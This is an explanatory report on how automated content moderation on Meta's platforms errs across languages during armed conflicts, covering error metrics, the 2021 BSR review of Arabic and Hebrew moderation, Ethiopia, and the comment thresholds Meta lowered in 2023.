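# Auditing how automated content moderation errs across languages during armed conflicts

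## How platforms remove posts automatically during a war, and what counts as an error

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules about what people may post. On the largest social media platforms, software does most of this work because no workforce could read everything. Users of Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items in a single quarter.

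Automated moderation software may make more mistakes in one language than in another. This matters during an armed conflict because the two sides often write in different languages. A platform may remove reporting, mourning or protest that breaks no rule (over-enforcement), or leave up incitement that its rules forbid (under-enforcement). Most of the public evidence concerns Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms, where Arabic speakers have mainly complained of wrongful removal. In Ethiopia, the main complaint has been about hate speech that platforms left up.

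### One post's path through the system

Suppose a man in Gaza posts a photograph of a damaged street with two lines of Arabic underneath. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how the company's systems process such a post. One group of engineers builds general models that recognise objects in photos or interpret text. A second group builds on these to make classifiers, narrower models that each predict whether a post breaks a given rule, such as the rule against hate speech or graphic violence. A classifier outputs a score that is roughly the likelihood of a violation. A separate enforcement system then uses this prediction to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone.

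The choice between these depends on thresholds. Suppose a platform does nothing below a score of 0.6, sends posts between 0.6 and 0.9 to a reviewer, and automatically removes anything higher. If the Gaza post scores 0.55, it stays up without review. At 0.7 it waits for a reviewer, and at 0.93 it is removed. The platform sets these thresholds and can change them overnight without changing the model, as Meta did in October 2023 when it lowered the score at which it hid some comments from the region.

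Most of the millions of daily removals happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Even when a user reports a post, a person may never read it, because Meta lets software settle the report whenever the software can analyse the post. Meta also trains its classifiers on human reviewers' decisions, which improves the classifiers if the reviewers were right but teaches them the same mistakes if the reviewers misread a dialect.

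When a platform removes a post, it can also penalize the account, from temporarily restricting features such as livestreaming to disabling the account entirely. One wrong decision may therefore silence a person for much longer than the post would have stayed in anyone's feed. An audit that counts only posts will not measure this effect.

Platforms remove some posts automatically without making a new judgement about them. They keep banks of images, videos and text that they have already found to break a rule, and software compares each upload with the bank. It treats a copy or near-copy the same way as the original. Matching is very good at finding copies, but if the original entry was a mistake, the software removes every copy too. Near-copies are harder to handle. Meta gives the example of a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that headline, and a nearly identical image in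 which two changed words make the headline true. If the tool requires a very close match, it misses the screenshot, but if it allows looser matches, it removes the accurate version. During a war, a loose tool could likewise remove a news programme that replays part of an armed group's video to report on it.

Keyword blocklists are cruder still. Software blocks or hides anything that contains a word, phrase or hashtag on the platform's list. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the Jerusalem mosque that is Islam's third-holiest site and was then a flashpoint of the conflict. The company later apologised for confusing the mosque with a terrorist group, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story from October 2021 that draws on internal documents. Blocklists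 also miss posts they are meant to catch. CyberWell, a non-profit that works against antisemitism online, found that people praising attackers in Arabic posts had altered letters or put dots between words to get past the filters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*.

An auditor who finds a wrongly removed post will want to know which tool removed it, because the fix depends on the tool. A platform can quickly delete a bad blocklist entry, but it needs new training data to correct a classifier that mislabels Palestinian slang.

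### Counting the errors

The same mistakes can produce a low or high error rate, depending on the total they are divided by. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts in one language in one week, and 1,000 of them break a rule. The platform removes 800 of those and misses 200. It also removes 990 of the 99,000 posts that break no rule.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all posts that break the rule | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 | 1% |
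| False positive rate | Share of rule-abiding posts that the platform wrongly removes | 990 ÷ 99,000 | 1% |
| False negative rate | Share of rule-breaking posts that the platform misses | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| False discovery rate | Share of removals that were wrong | 990 ÷ 1,790 | 55% |
| Precision | Share of removals that were right | 800 ÷ 1,790 | 45% |

Research papers often report recall instead of the false negative rate. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform catches, here 80%.

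Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a platform's rules, and its automated system removes 80% of those and 1% of the innocent posts. The system then removes 800 violating posts and 990 innocent ones, because innocent posts are so much more common. The company could truthfully say that its system leaves 99% of innocent posts alone, even though a critic would be right that more than half of its removals were wrong.

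For the same reason the false discovery rate moves with prevalence even when the classifier stays exactly as it was. Write p for prevalence, f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate:

False discovery rate = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

The number of rule-breaking posts might rise from 1,000 to 5,000 in the first week of a war. If f stays at 1% and m at 20%, the platform then removes 4,000 posts rightly and 950 wrongly, and the false discovery rate falls to 19%. If only 100 posts break the rule, the rate rises to 93%. Equally good classifiers can therefore have very different precision in two languages with different amounts of violating content.

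Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold raised the number of violating posts caught in the original example from 800 to 900 and doubled the wrongful removals to 1,980, the false negative rate would halve to 10%, but the false discovery rate would rise to 69%.

All of these calculations assume that auditors know which posts break the rule. In practice, auditors have people read a sample of posts and judge each one. They then compare the platform's decision on each post with this judgement, called the reference label.

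Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The report also stated that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of all content, which measures the same mistakes against a much larger total. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

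Averages this broad can hide a very bad result in a language with few removals. Suppose precision is 92% everywhere except in one language that accounts for 2% of removals, where half the removals are wrong. The global figure would still be 91.2%. Averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives during a "very brief period" at the end of 2025. A quarterly average would likewise obscure a spike in errors during the worst week of a war. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on, so the figure does not measure violations that stayed up.

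Meta's prevalence figures measure the share of viewed content that violates its rules, as TechRound notes, so widely seen violations count for more. Meta estimates these figures by labelling samples, and changes in labelling can change the results. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training of its labellers.

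### Language and dialect

Arabic has a formal written standard that newspapers and officials use from Morocco to Iraq, but people speak in regional varieties and tend to write the same way on social media. The word for "now" is *halla'* in Jerusalem or Damascus, *dilwa'ti* in Cairo and *daba* in Casablanca. Many people also type Arabic in Latin letters, with numerals for the sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. A classifier trained mostly on news text, or mostly on Egyptian posts, has little basis for classifying a Palestinian insult or joke.

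Human reviewers have trouble with dialects too. The Associated Press reported that most of Facebook's Arabic moderators in 2021 were Moroccans who struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects and sometimes used Google Translate. Classifiers learn from decisions like these moderators' rulings.

Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, shares its script with Tigrinya, the main language of the Tigray region, where civil war broke out in November 2020. Researchers call both low-resource languages because developers have little digital text in them to train on, and much less that is labelled. The labelled text that does exist may be poor. EFF, a digital rights group in the United States, cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies in datasets for Kiswahili and for Maghrebi Arabic, the varieties of Arabic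 spoken in north-west Africa. These problems arose partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak those languages.

Some languages had no working tool. The Associated Press reported that Facebook had no bank of slurs and hate terms for Afghanistan, so it could not build filters to catch the worst posts there. It also lacked adequate filters for Hindi and Bengali. Those gaps date from 2021 or before, and Meta may have closed some of them since. A missing classifier produces no wrongful removals, so an audit that looked only for those would find no errors in such a language, even if hate speech stayed up.

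### What war changes

When fighting starts, people post more. As Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out, wrongful removals grow with the volume of enforcement even if precision holds steady. Queues for human review also lengthen, so the platform has to let posts wait or hand more decisions to software. Organised complaints add to the load. Ashraf Zeitoon, who ran Facebook's policy work in the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, told the Associated Press that Israeli security agencies "flood our system" with takedown demands. Syrian activists said supporters of Bashar al-Assad flagged dissidents' posts in bulk.

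The vocabulary also shifts within days, as people start using names of villages, weapons and military operations, along with new slurs and nicknames, that hardly appear in training data from before the war. A phrase that used to appear mainly in threats may now appear mainly in news reports, and a classifier that learned the old associations will still score it as a threat.

Platforms also change their rules during a war. In March 2022, Meta temporarily let users in Ukraine and some nearby countries express violent sentiments about invading Russian soldiers that it would otherwise have removed. A classifier trained on the ordinary rule keeps applying that rule until engineers retrain it or work around it. An audit therefore has to base each reference label on the rule that applied on the day of the decision.

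Terrorism designations probably do more than anything else to expose one side's ordinary speech to removal. Meta keeps a list of dangerous individuals and organisations, modelled on the US government's. In 2021 it included Hamas, which ruled Gaza, and Hezbollah, which held seats in Lebanon's parliament. The Associated Press found that satire, criticism or a bare mention of a listed group could be grounds for a takedown. Residents of Gaza could hardly write about their local authorities without naming a listed group, a problem residents of Tel Aviv did not have when writing about the Israeli government. The same rule therefore affected far more everyday writing in Arabic than in Hebrew.

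Mistakes also do more harm in wartime. During the 2021 fighting, activists in Gaza and the West Bank lost the ability to livestream, and whole archives of the conflict vanished from feeds that people relied on for information. An appeal may restore a post, but a warning about a dangerous road is of little use a day late. A review for Meta later found that over-enforcement during the fighting was heavier in Arabic than in Hebrew. Other groups lose posts this way too. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, testified in July 2026 that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 he had heard from Jewish communities whose posts against antisemitism Meta's systems had removed. Mistakes also include missed violations, which are most dangerous where armed groups are ready to act on what they read.

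### Enforcement since January 2025

Until January 2025, Meta's software searched for violations of a wide range of rules before anyone reported them, which is called proactive enforcement. Meta then narrowed the search to illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Meta, 2026). For many other rules, it now waits for users to report a post. Meta said it wanted to reduce wrongful removals.

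Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%, according to *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, a Jerusalem Post article on Good's testimony to an Australian royal commission. Asked for a plausible explanation, Good said he did not know. He argued that acting on reports is less prone to over-enforcement, but accepted that some violating posts may stay up because nobody reports them. Meta had also loosened the wording of its rules on hateful content, so the drop reflects fewer prohibitions as well as less searching, and the totals do not show how much each contributed. The drop also makes the precision figures less impressive because, as Social Media Today objected, a platform that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes.

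The change probably has uneven effects during a war. Meta still proactively enforces its terrorism rules, which catch ordinary posts about Hamas and Hezbollah. Enforcement against hate speech, the main concern in Ethiopia, now depends much more on someone reporting it. Over-enforcement in Arabic will therefore probably persist under the terrorism rules while under-enforcement of the hate speech rules grows, although Meta's global totals can't show whether this is happening. An audit that pools results across all the rules could easily miss both problems.

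Moderation is also moving from conventional classifiers, which learn a rule from thousands of labelled posts, towards large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. These models have already learned from huge amounts of text in many languages, and they can read a post alongside the wording of the rule and give a decision with reasons. In principle, this helps most where labelled posts are scarce. Meta announced in March 2026 that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and that it would rely less on outside contractors for review. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta committed to deploying each model only after it had consistently beaten existing methods in tests that compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers.

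Meta said the transition would take place over "the next few years", but it seems to be moving faster. By June 2026, language models were handling roughly half of the moderation requests that used to go to people, and Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times investigation that The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises. Meta responded that its models make 13% fewer errors than human moderators and catch 10% more real violations. Employees complained that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the same investigation. The models learned partly from earlier human rulings on appeals, so they may repeat some of the errors in those rulings. Meta has also told staff to switch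 from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and error rates measured for one model do not carry over to its replacement.

The 98% figure describes coverage, and a model can process a post in Tigrinya and still misread it. The test results that Meta published in March concern scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and hijacked accounts. They include no error rate for any single language, and none for the rules on terrorism or hate speech. Errors could rise in a small language despite an overall cut of 13%, because a small language has little effect on the total. For the same reason, global precision can be 91% when precision in a small language is 50%. Meta has also said it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If a model that misreads a dialect also helps label the sample, the published figure will exclude the violations that the model missed.

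The Oversight Board is a group of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in low-resource languages. They also warned that safeguards have to keep pace with fast-moving crises, and urged Meta to publish test results that show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

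On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board invited public comments for a report to guide the whole industry. In the invitation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, what research exists on low-resource languages, and how to test and audit the new systems. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's deployment. In its reply, CyberWell (2026) concentrated on missed violations: coded words, hateful jokes with a disclaimer attached, and comments that look harmless until read with the post above them.

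## What human rights due diligence reports measured

Meta's published accuracy figures pool every language, so nobody can use them to compare Arabic with Hebrew. An outside comparison exists for one episode, the fighting in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. In September 2022, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network, published a review of Meta's conduct during the fighting. Meta commissioned the review and gave BSR internal data.

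BSR's review was a form of human rights due diligence, in which a company examines how its business affects people's rights. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to look for such effects, address the harmful ones and track whether their response works. A reviewer doing this talks to the people affected, looks for patterns of harm and recommends changes. Many of the gaps in BSR's findings exist because it took this approach and did not draw a sample and count errors, as an auditor must do to measure an error rate.

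### The Al Jazeera case

On 10 May 2021 a Facebook user in Egypt shared a news post from Al Jazeera's Arabic page about an ultimatum from the Al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas. The Brigades demanded that Israeli soldiers leave al-Aqsa Mosque and a nearby neighbourhood by six that evening. The user added one word in Arabic, "Ooh". Another user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it.

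The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* describes the user's appeal. A routing error sent it to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who did not speak Arabic and worked from a machine translation. That reviewer upheld the removal. Facebook stopped the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for thirty, while Al Jazeera's original post stayed up. Facebook restored the user's post only after the Board took the case. Facebook could not explain why two reviewers had found a violation, because moderators do not have to record their reasons. An auditor checking the company's records would therefore have found two matching wrong decisions and no recorded reasons for either.

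The Board had also received complaints that Facebook removed too much Palestinian and Arabic content, and noted criticism that Facebook left up incitement against Israeli civilians. In September 2021 it recommended that an independent body associated with neither side determine whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content "without bias", including in its use of automation. It wanted the examination to cover posts from inside and outside the region, and incitement against any target.

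Meta accepted this request in full in *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* (2021), named BSR as the reviewer and promised to publish in the first quarter of 2022. BSR finished the work in April 2022, and the report came out five months later. Meta had begun planning a review before the Board asked for one, and it chose a rapid exercise over a full human rights impact assessment so the work could start quickly.

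### What BSR found

BSR interviewed Meta staff and a wide range of people in Israel, the Palestinian territories and elsewhere. It also looked at Meta's data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel or Palestine, at decisions by software and by human reviewers, and at individual removals and account restrictions. The review covered Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but only for May 2021.

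BSR found more over-enforcement per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta's software also detected potentially violating posts at significantly higher rates in Arabic. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's terrorism rules and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A higher detection rate doesn't prove error, since the flagged posts may have actually broken the rules.

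BSR concluded that Meta under-enforced its policies more in Hebrew, though the evidence for this is weaker. Meta had no measure of missed violations, so BSR relied on internal documents and staff interviews. These pointed to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and wrongly restricted their accounts. It left up posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas, including some by Palestinian political authorities. Groups that monitor antisemitism had collected posts that they considered clear violations and that Meta had missed. BSR could not verify their data, and Meta had no figures of its own because it recorded how severe hate speech was but not whom it attacked. Some of these posts were in smaller European languages that Meta's staff did not cover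 well, so an audit confined to Arabic and Hebrew would have missed them.

The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language. Wrongful removals left "false" strikes on people's accounts, which made their later posts less visible. Users who never appealed kept those strikes. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to search for, but not when it had pushed their posts down the feed, so complaints about lost reach were hard to check. Some reach was also lost because Meta had deliberately reduced the spread of all repeatedly reshared content in the area, and because two Instagram faults affected stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May.

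BSR traced the block on #AlAqsa to a worker in Meta's outsourced services who carelessly added it to the hashtag blocklist. The worker was taking terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published the reason the next day. Even a thorough test of Meta's Arabic classifiers would not have caught the mistake, because a person made it while working from a list.

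### Proposed causes and the argument about bias

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, because fewer people speak it and the classifiers were trained on data from human reviewers who sometimes misunderstood it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the events. BSR reported no test of the classifiers on separate dialects, and it listed these explanations as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

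Legal and company rules also contributed. US law forbids companies to give "material support" to designated foreign terrorist organisations, and BSR noted that governments' terrorism lists focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Meta's own rule made no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so a Gaza resident could break it by praising the local authorities for repairing a water main. Violations carried especially heavy penalties. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off its list.

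An audit of error rates would not detect inequality in the rules themselves. The post about the water main broke Meta's rule as written, so even a perfect classifier would have removed it, and an auditor would have to count the removal as correct.

The Board had asked about bias without defining it. BSR called bias intentional if Meta deliberately treated some people differently, and unintentional if a policy that looked neutral or existed for legal reasons affected some people differently. It found no intentional bias across the company or in individual employees, but it found several instances of unintentional bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

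Human Rights Watch and dozens of other organisations welcomed the report in a joint statement but rejected the word "unintentional". They argued that they had complained to Meta about these effects for years, and that a bias a company knows about and fails to correct becomes intentional. BSR had addressed a partly different question by looking for evidence of what people at Meta had set out to do. Its report cannot show whether the bias was intentional in the signatories' sense, because it covers a single month and does not examine how Meta had handled earlier warnings.

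The signatories also thought BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. They said Israel's cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of voluntary takedown requests a year, and that Meta has historically complied with around 90% of them. When the Oversight Board asked how many requests Israel had made during the 2021 conflict, Facebook declined to say. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell which removals began with a government request and which began with a classifier.

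### What the comparison leaves open

BSR's main comparison divides wrongful removals by people, whereas the usual error rates divide them by posts or by removals.

Suppose two languages have a million users each, but speakers of the first live in a war zone and post far more, writing 8 million rule-abiding posts in a month to the other group's 2 million. If a platform wrongly removes 2,000 posts in the first language and 500 in the second, the false positive rate is 0.025% in both. If it removes 8,000 posts in total in the first language and 2,000 in the second, the false discovery rate is 25% in both. The platform's tools are equally accurate in the two languages by both measures, but speakers of the first lose four times as many legitimate posts per person.

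The result for Arabic therefore describes the burden on a population. That burden could have come from a poor Arabic classifier, an equally good classifier that had more posts to judge, or a rule that covered more of what people in Gaza wanted to discuss. It is a real harm in each case, but each cause calls for a different remedy.

BSR acknowledged that Meta could estimate the prevalence of violations in a whole market, such as all Arabic content, but not in a single country. BSR therefore had no "ground truth" for how much enforcement to expect in Israel and Palestine, and could not adjust for any difference in how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. It explained in a footnote that by over-enforcement and under-enforcement it meant only that it had identified instances of each. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, which requires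 a count.

BSR did not state how many removals it examined, what share of them were wrong, or who judged them to be wrong. Meta had supplied the data to help BSR understand events and check what it heard in interviews, and BSR considered the data unfit for detailed publication. BSR also warned readers not to treat its conclusions as an audit. Meta had also commissioned the work, which raises a separate question about independence.

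The direction of the Arabic finding is still believable. BSR saw internal data that outside critics could not, and most of the mechanisms it described would produce errors in that direction: a terrorism rule that covered Gaza's government, an Arabic classifier with no Hebrew equivalent, and reviewers who may not have known the dialect. Without figures, a reader cannot tell whether Arabic speakers lost slightly more legitimate posts per person or ten times as many.

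### Meta's follow-up

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its first response, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten and part of another four, said it would assess the feasibility of six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. It added that publishing a response did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*, Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, stressed that BSR had found no intentional bias, and she acknowledged its concerns about unintended effects on Palestinians. She wrote that the #AlAqsa error "never should have happened in the first place".

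Meta then reported on its progress in September 2023, September 2024 and December 2025. The table tracks the recommendations that matter most for measuring errors.

| BSR's recommendation | What Meta reported | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Launched a hostile speech classifier by September 2022 | Implemented |
| Assess whether to build an Arabic classifier for specific dialects | Studied the idea and decided to add software that identifies dialects | Implemented |
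| Route Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect | Launched a routing system in November 2024 | Implemented |
| Assess the accuracy of terrorism enforcement in Arabic | Pointed to an accuracy programme it already had | Implemented |
| Gauge over- and under-enforcement during crises | Pointed to monitoring it already did | Implemented |
| Publish the number of government reports about legal content | Still building systems to count them | In progress |
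| Track the prevalence of hate speech by target group | Explored methods, then cited limited resources | Dropped |

Routing Arabic content by dialect took longest. In the first update, Meta (2023) said a review of two years of data had convinced it that this routing would make moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise. It was still building the system when war broke out in Gaza that October, and launched it thirteen months later. Meta (2024) reported that in the meantime it had improved Arabic routing in other ways and put more resources into moderating Hebrew.

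Meta also loosened its terrorism rule by replacing its ban on "praise" for listed groups with a narrower ban on "glorification" and allowing more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements. It stopped giving accounts a strike for unclear references to some listed events and ideologies, though it still removed the posts. These changes relate to BSR's concerns about the rule and the strikes, and they could have reduced the burden on Palestinian users without making any classifier more accurate.

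In the last update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. However, Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and several recommendations asked the company only to review or assess something. Meta considered four of the 16 already satisfied by September 2022 and had previously listed them in another category. Two of those four are the recommendations on the accuracy of Arabic enforcement and on errors during crises. Meta said its existing work satisfied both, but published no results for either.

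Neither the 2022 response nor any of the three updates gives an error rate for Arabic, Hebrew or any dialect. Meta expects dialect routing to reduce errors, but it has not published a comparison of accuracy before and after the launch, or any accuracy figures for the Hebrew classifier. In an October 2024 letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society groups asked for that classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, and for evidence that Meta monitors errors during crises. They acknowledged that Meta had made important changes, but wrote that it still removed too much content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread. The letter gives no error rates, which the groups could hardly have calculated without Meta's data. A leaked account of Meta's quality checks on Hebrew is also relevant to this dispute.

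Meta dropped the work on prevalence. In 2022 it had warned that classifying hate speech by its target ran "certain profiling risks", and in 2025 it cited a lack of resources and other priorities. As a result, its reports will not show whether antisemitic or anti-Arab posts increase during the next war, or what share of them its systems miss.

In a 2021 case about a Punjabi post in India, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook publish error rates for each rule by country and language. Meta (2022) said in November that it aimed to launch accuracy metrics by the end of 2023, and listed some difficulties, such as deciding what counts as a country's market and stopping abusers from exploiting what it published. It released its first global precision figures about two years after that target and did not break them down by language. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table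 from June 2026, still lists the recommendation as in progress.

Meta refused two narrower requests for error rates. The first was for rates on "praise" and "support" of listed groups, by region and language, which would have covered the rule central to BSR's findings. The second was for the rates of its banks of matched images and videos, by rule. Meta argued that figures for individual banks would confuse readers because matching is only one part of a larger system. That is a fair caution about interpreting the figures, but Meta could have published them with an explanation.

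### The review the Board requested for Ethiopia

In July 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, a Facebook user wrote in Amharic that Tigrayan civilians had helped Tigrayan forces rape and loot in the town of Raya Kobo. Nearly 5,000 people saw the post in about a day, and some commented with calls for revenge. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, Meta's Amharic classifier flagged the post but scored it far too low for automatic removal. A human reviewer saw it only because Meta regularly samples Amharic posts with both high and low scores to improve the classifier.

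Two Amharic-speaking moderators judged the post to be hate speech. Meta later decided they were wrong and restored it. The Board then ordered Meta to remove it again under a different rule, which forbids unverifiable rumours that could contribute to imminent violence. Every reviewer had access to competent Amharic, so the difficulty was deciding what the rules required.

In December 2021 the Board asked Meta to commission an independent review of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and dangerous rumours in Ethiopia. It wanted the review to examine whether Meta's language capabilities were adequate to protect users there. Meta had listed Amharic and Oromo among the languages its hate speech classifiers covered, and it had human reviewers for both, as well as for Tigrinya and Somali. The Board asked that the review cover the period from June 2020, take no more than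 six months and be published in full.

A month later, Meta said in a note added to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Situation* (2021) that it would assess whether such a project was feasible. It explained that due diligence often takes a year or more and uses mostly qualitative methods, and that people in a war zone may not feel safe taking part. These are real obstacles, though BSR had finished a review of another conflict in about eight months.

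Meta and the Oversight Board give different accounts of what happened next. In its status table, Meta marks the recommendation as "implementing in part" and "complete". The Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024) reports that Meta had described the review as work it already does, but published nothing to demonstrate this. By the Board's account, Ethiopia has no public counterpart to the BSR report.

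Outside investigators have filled part of the gap. Amnesty International (2023) quoted a warning in an internal Meta document from 2020 that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" to stop harmful content in Ethiopia. Several people told its researchers that they saw no point in reporting posts because Meta responded slowly or refused to remove them. Their reluctance matters more now that Meta relies on user reports to find most hate speech. Amnesty International also argued that Meta claimed to have learned from the failures that preceded the 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, then repeated many of them in Ethiopia. It documented hate speech that Meta missed and the harm that people suffered, but estimating how often Meta missed such posts in Amharic or Tigrinya would require a sample of the posts that nobody reported.

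## What leaked documents and complaint records show

BSR's review covered one month in 2021. For the much longer war that began in October 2023, outsiders have had to rely mostly on documents leaked by Meta employees, user complaints and public data collected by journalists. The leaks disclosed settings and procedures that Meta had not published, and the complaints document individual mistakes, but neither contains an error rate for any language.

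### Lower thresholds for comments

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Two weeks later, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents, described Meta's response. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its software estimated at least an 80% chance of a violation. It cut that threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories when hateful comments kept coming from there. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) listed the places under the 40% threshold as Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and, at first, the Palestinian territories.

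A comment with a score of 30% would have been hidden if its author was in Ramallah, but would have stayed visible if the author was in Beirut or Tel Aviv. Because the threshold depended on the commenter's location, it could differ for two people writing the same dialect of Arabic if one was in Israel and the other in the West Bank.

Shtaya wrote that Meta removed the comments, but the newspaper reported that Meta was "hiding any comment deemed 40% likely to be inflammatory", as quoted by US senator Elizabeth Warren in a December 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive. Hiding is the better-supported account because the quotation comes directly from the original report. It is a milder penalty than removal, but it is harder to audit because people may never learn that Meta has hidden their comments and so never complain.

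The thresholds allow a rough estimate of the share of comments hidden by mistake. If Meta's scores were accurate, about 25% of the comments that scored 25% broke a rule, as did about 40% of those that scored 40%. Between 60% and 75% of the comments caught only by the lower Palestinian threshold would then have broken no rule. For example, if 10,000 comments in that range had an average score of 32%, Meta would have hidden 3,200 violations and 6,800 legitimate comments. The share of mistakes among all hidden comments would be smaller, because comments with higher scores break the rules more often.

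Nobody outside Meta knows whether the scores were that accurate. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers performed worse on the Palestinian dialect, and a sudden rise in hateful comments could have made a comment with a given score more likely to be a real violation.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises the reason Meta gave the newspaper for singling out the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson said that more comments from there broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Meta was apparently trying to leave a similar amount of hateful comment visible in each place. To do that, it accepted a greater risk of hiding a harmless comment from a Palestinian than from anyone else in the region.

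Some employees objected at the time. An anonymous source later gave journalists internal documents about what appears to be the same change. According to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, an engineer warned in internal messages that the change risked "introducing a new bias" against Palestinians. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of Palestinians' comments, but said this was necessary because of a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. The engineer's warning was a prediction, and neither news report gives how many comments Meta hid or the results of any check on a sample of them.

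The 40% threshold may have had little effect on comments in Hebrew. Meta had told the Oversight Board by September 2023 that its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech was working. Shtaya wrote that soon after the attack, Meta admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. The Palestinian digital rights organisation 7amleh (2023) pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Meta's public claim that it had launched a functioning Hebrew classifier. Both statements could be true if the classifier ran on posts but not on comments. A Hebrew comment that the classifier did not score could not cross the classifier's threshold, however low Meta set it. It is unclear whether other tools covered Hebrew comments, or when Meta began using the classifier on them.

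It is hard to infer the cause of a moderation error from a single complaint. In one well-known case from those weeks, Instagram hid a comment of three Palestinian flag emojis, according to a headline that Warren cites from The Intercept, a US news site. Meta's spokesperson said that the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and that it had no special standard for the emoji. A 25% threshold could easily produce such a mistake, but so could a poorly trained classifier with an 80% threshold, and telling them apart would require the comment's score.

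### What the Oversight Board confirmed

In December 2023 the Oversight Board decided two cases about the war, its first under an expedited procedure. According to both decisions, Meta told the Board that it had lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers for hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic content removed material altogether. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board noted that this made missed violations less likely and wrongful removals more likely.

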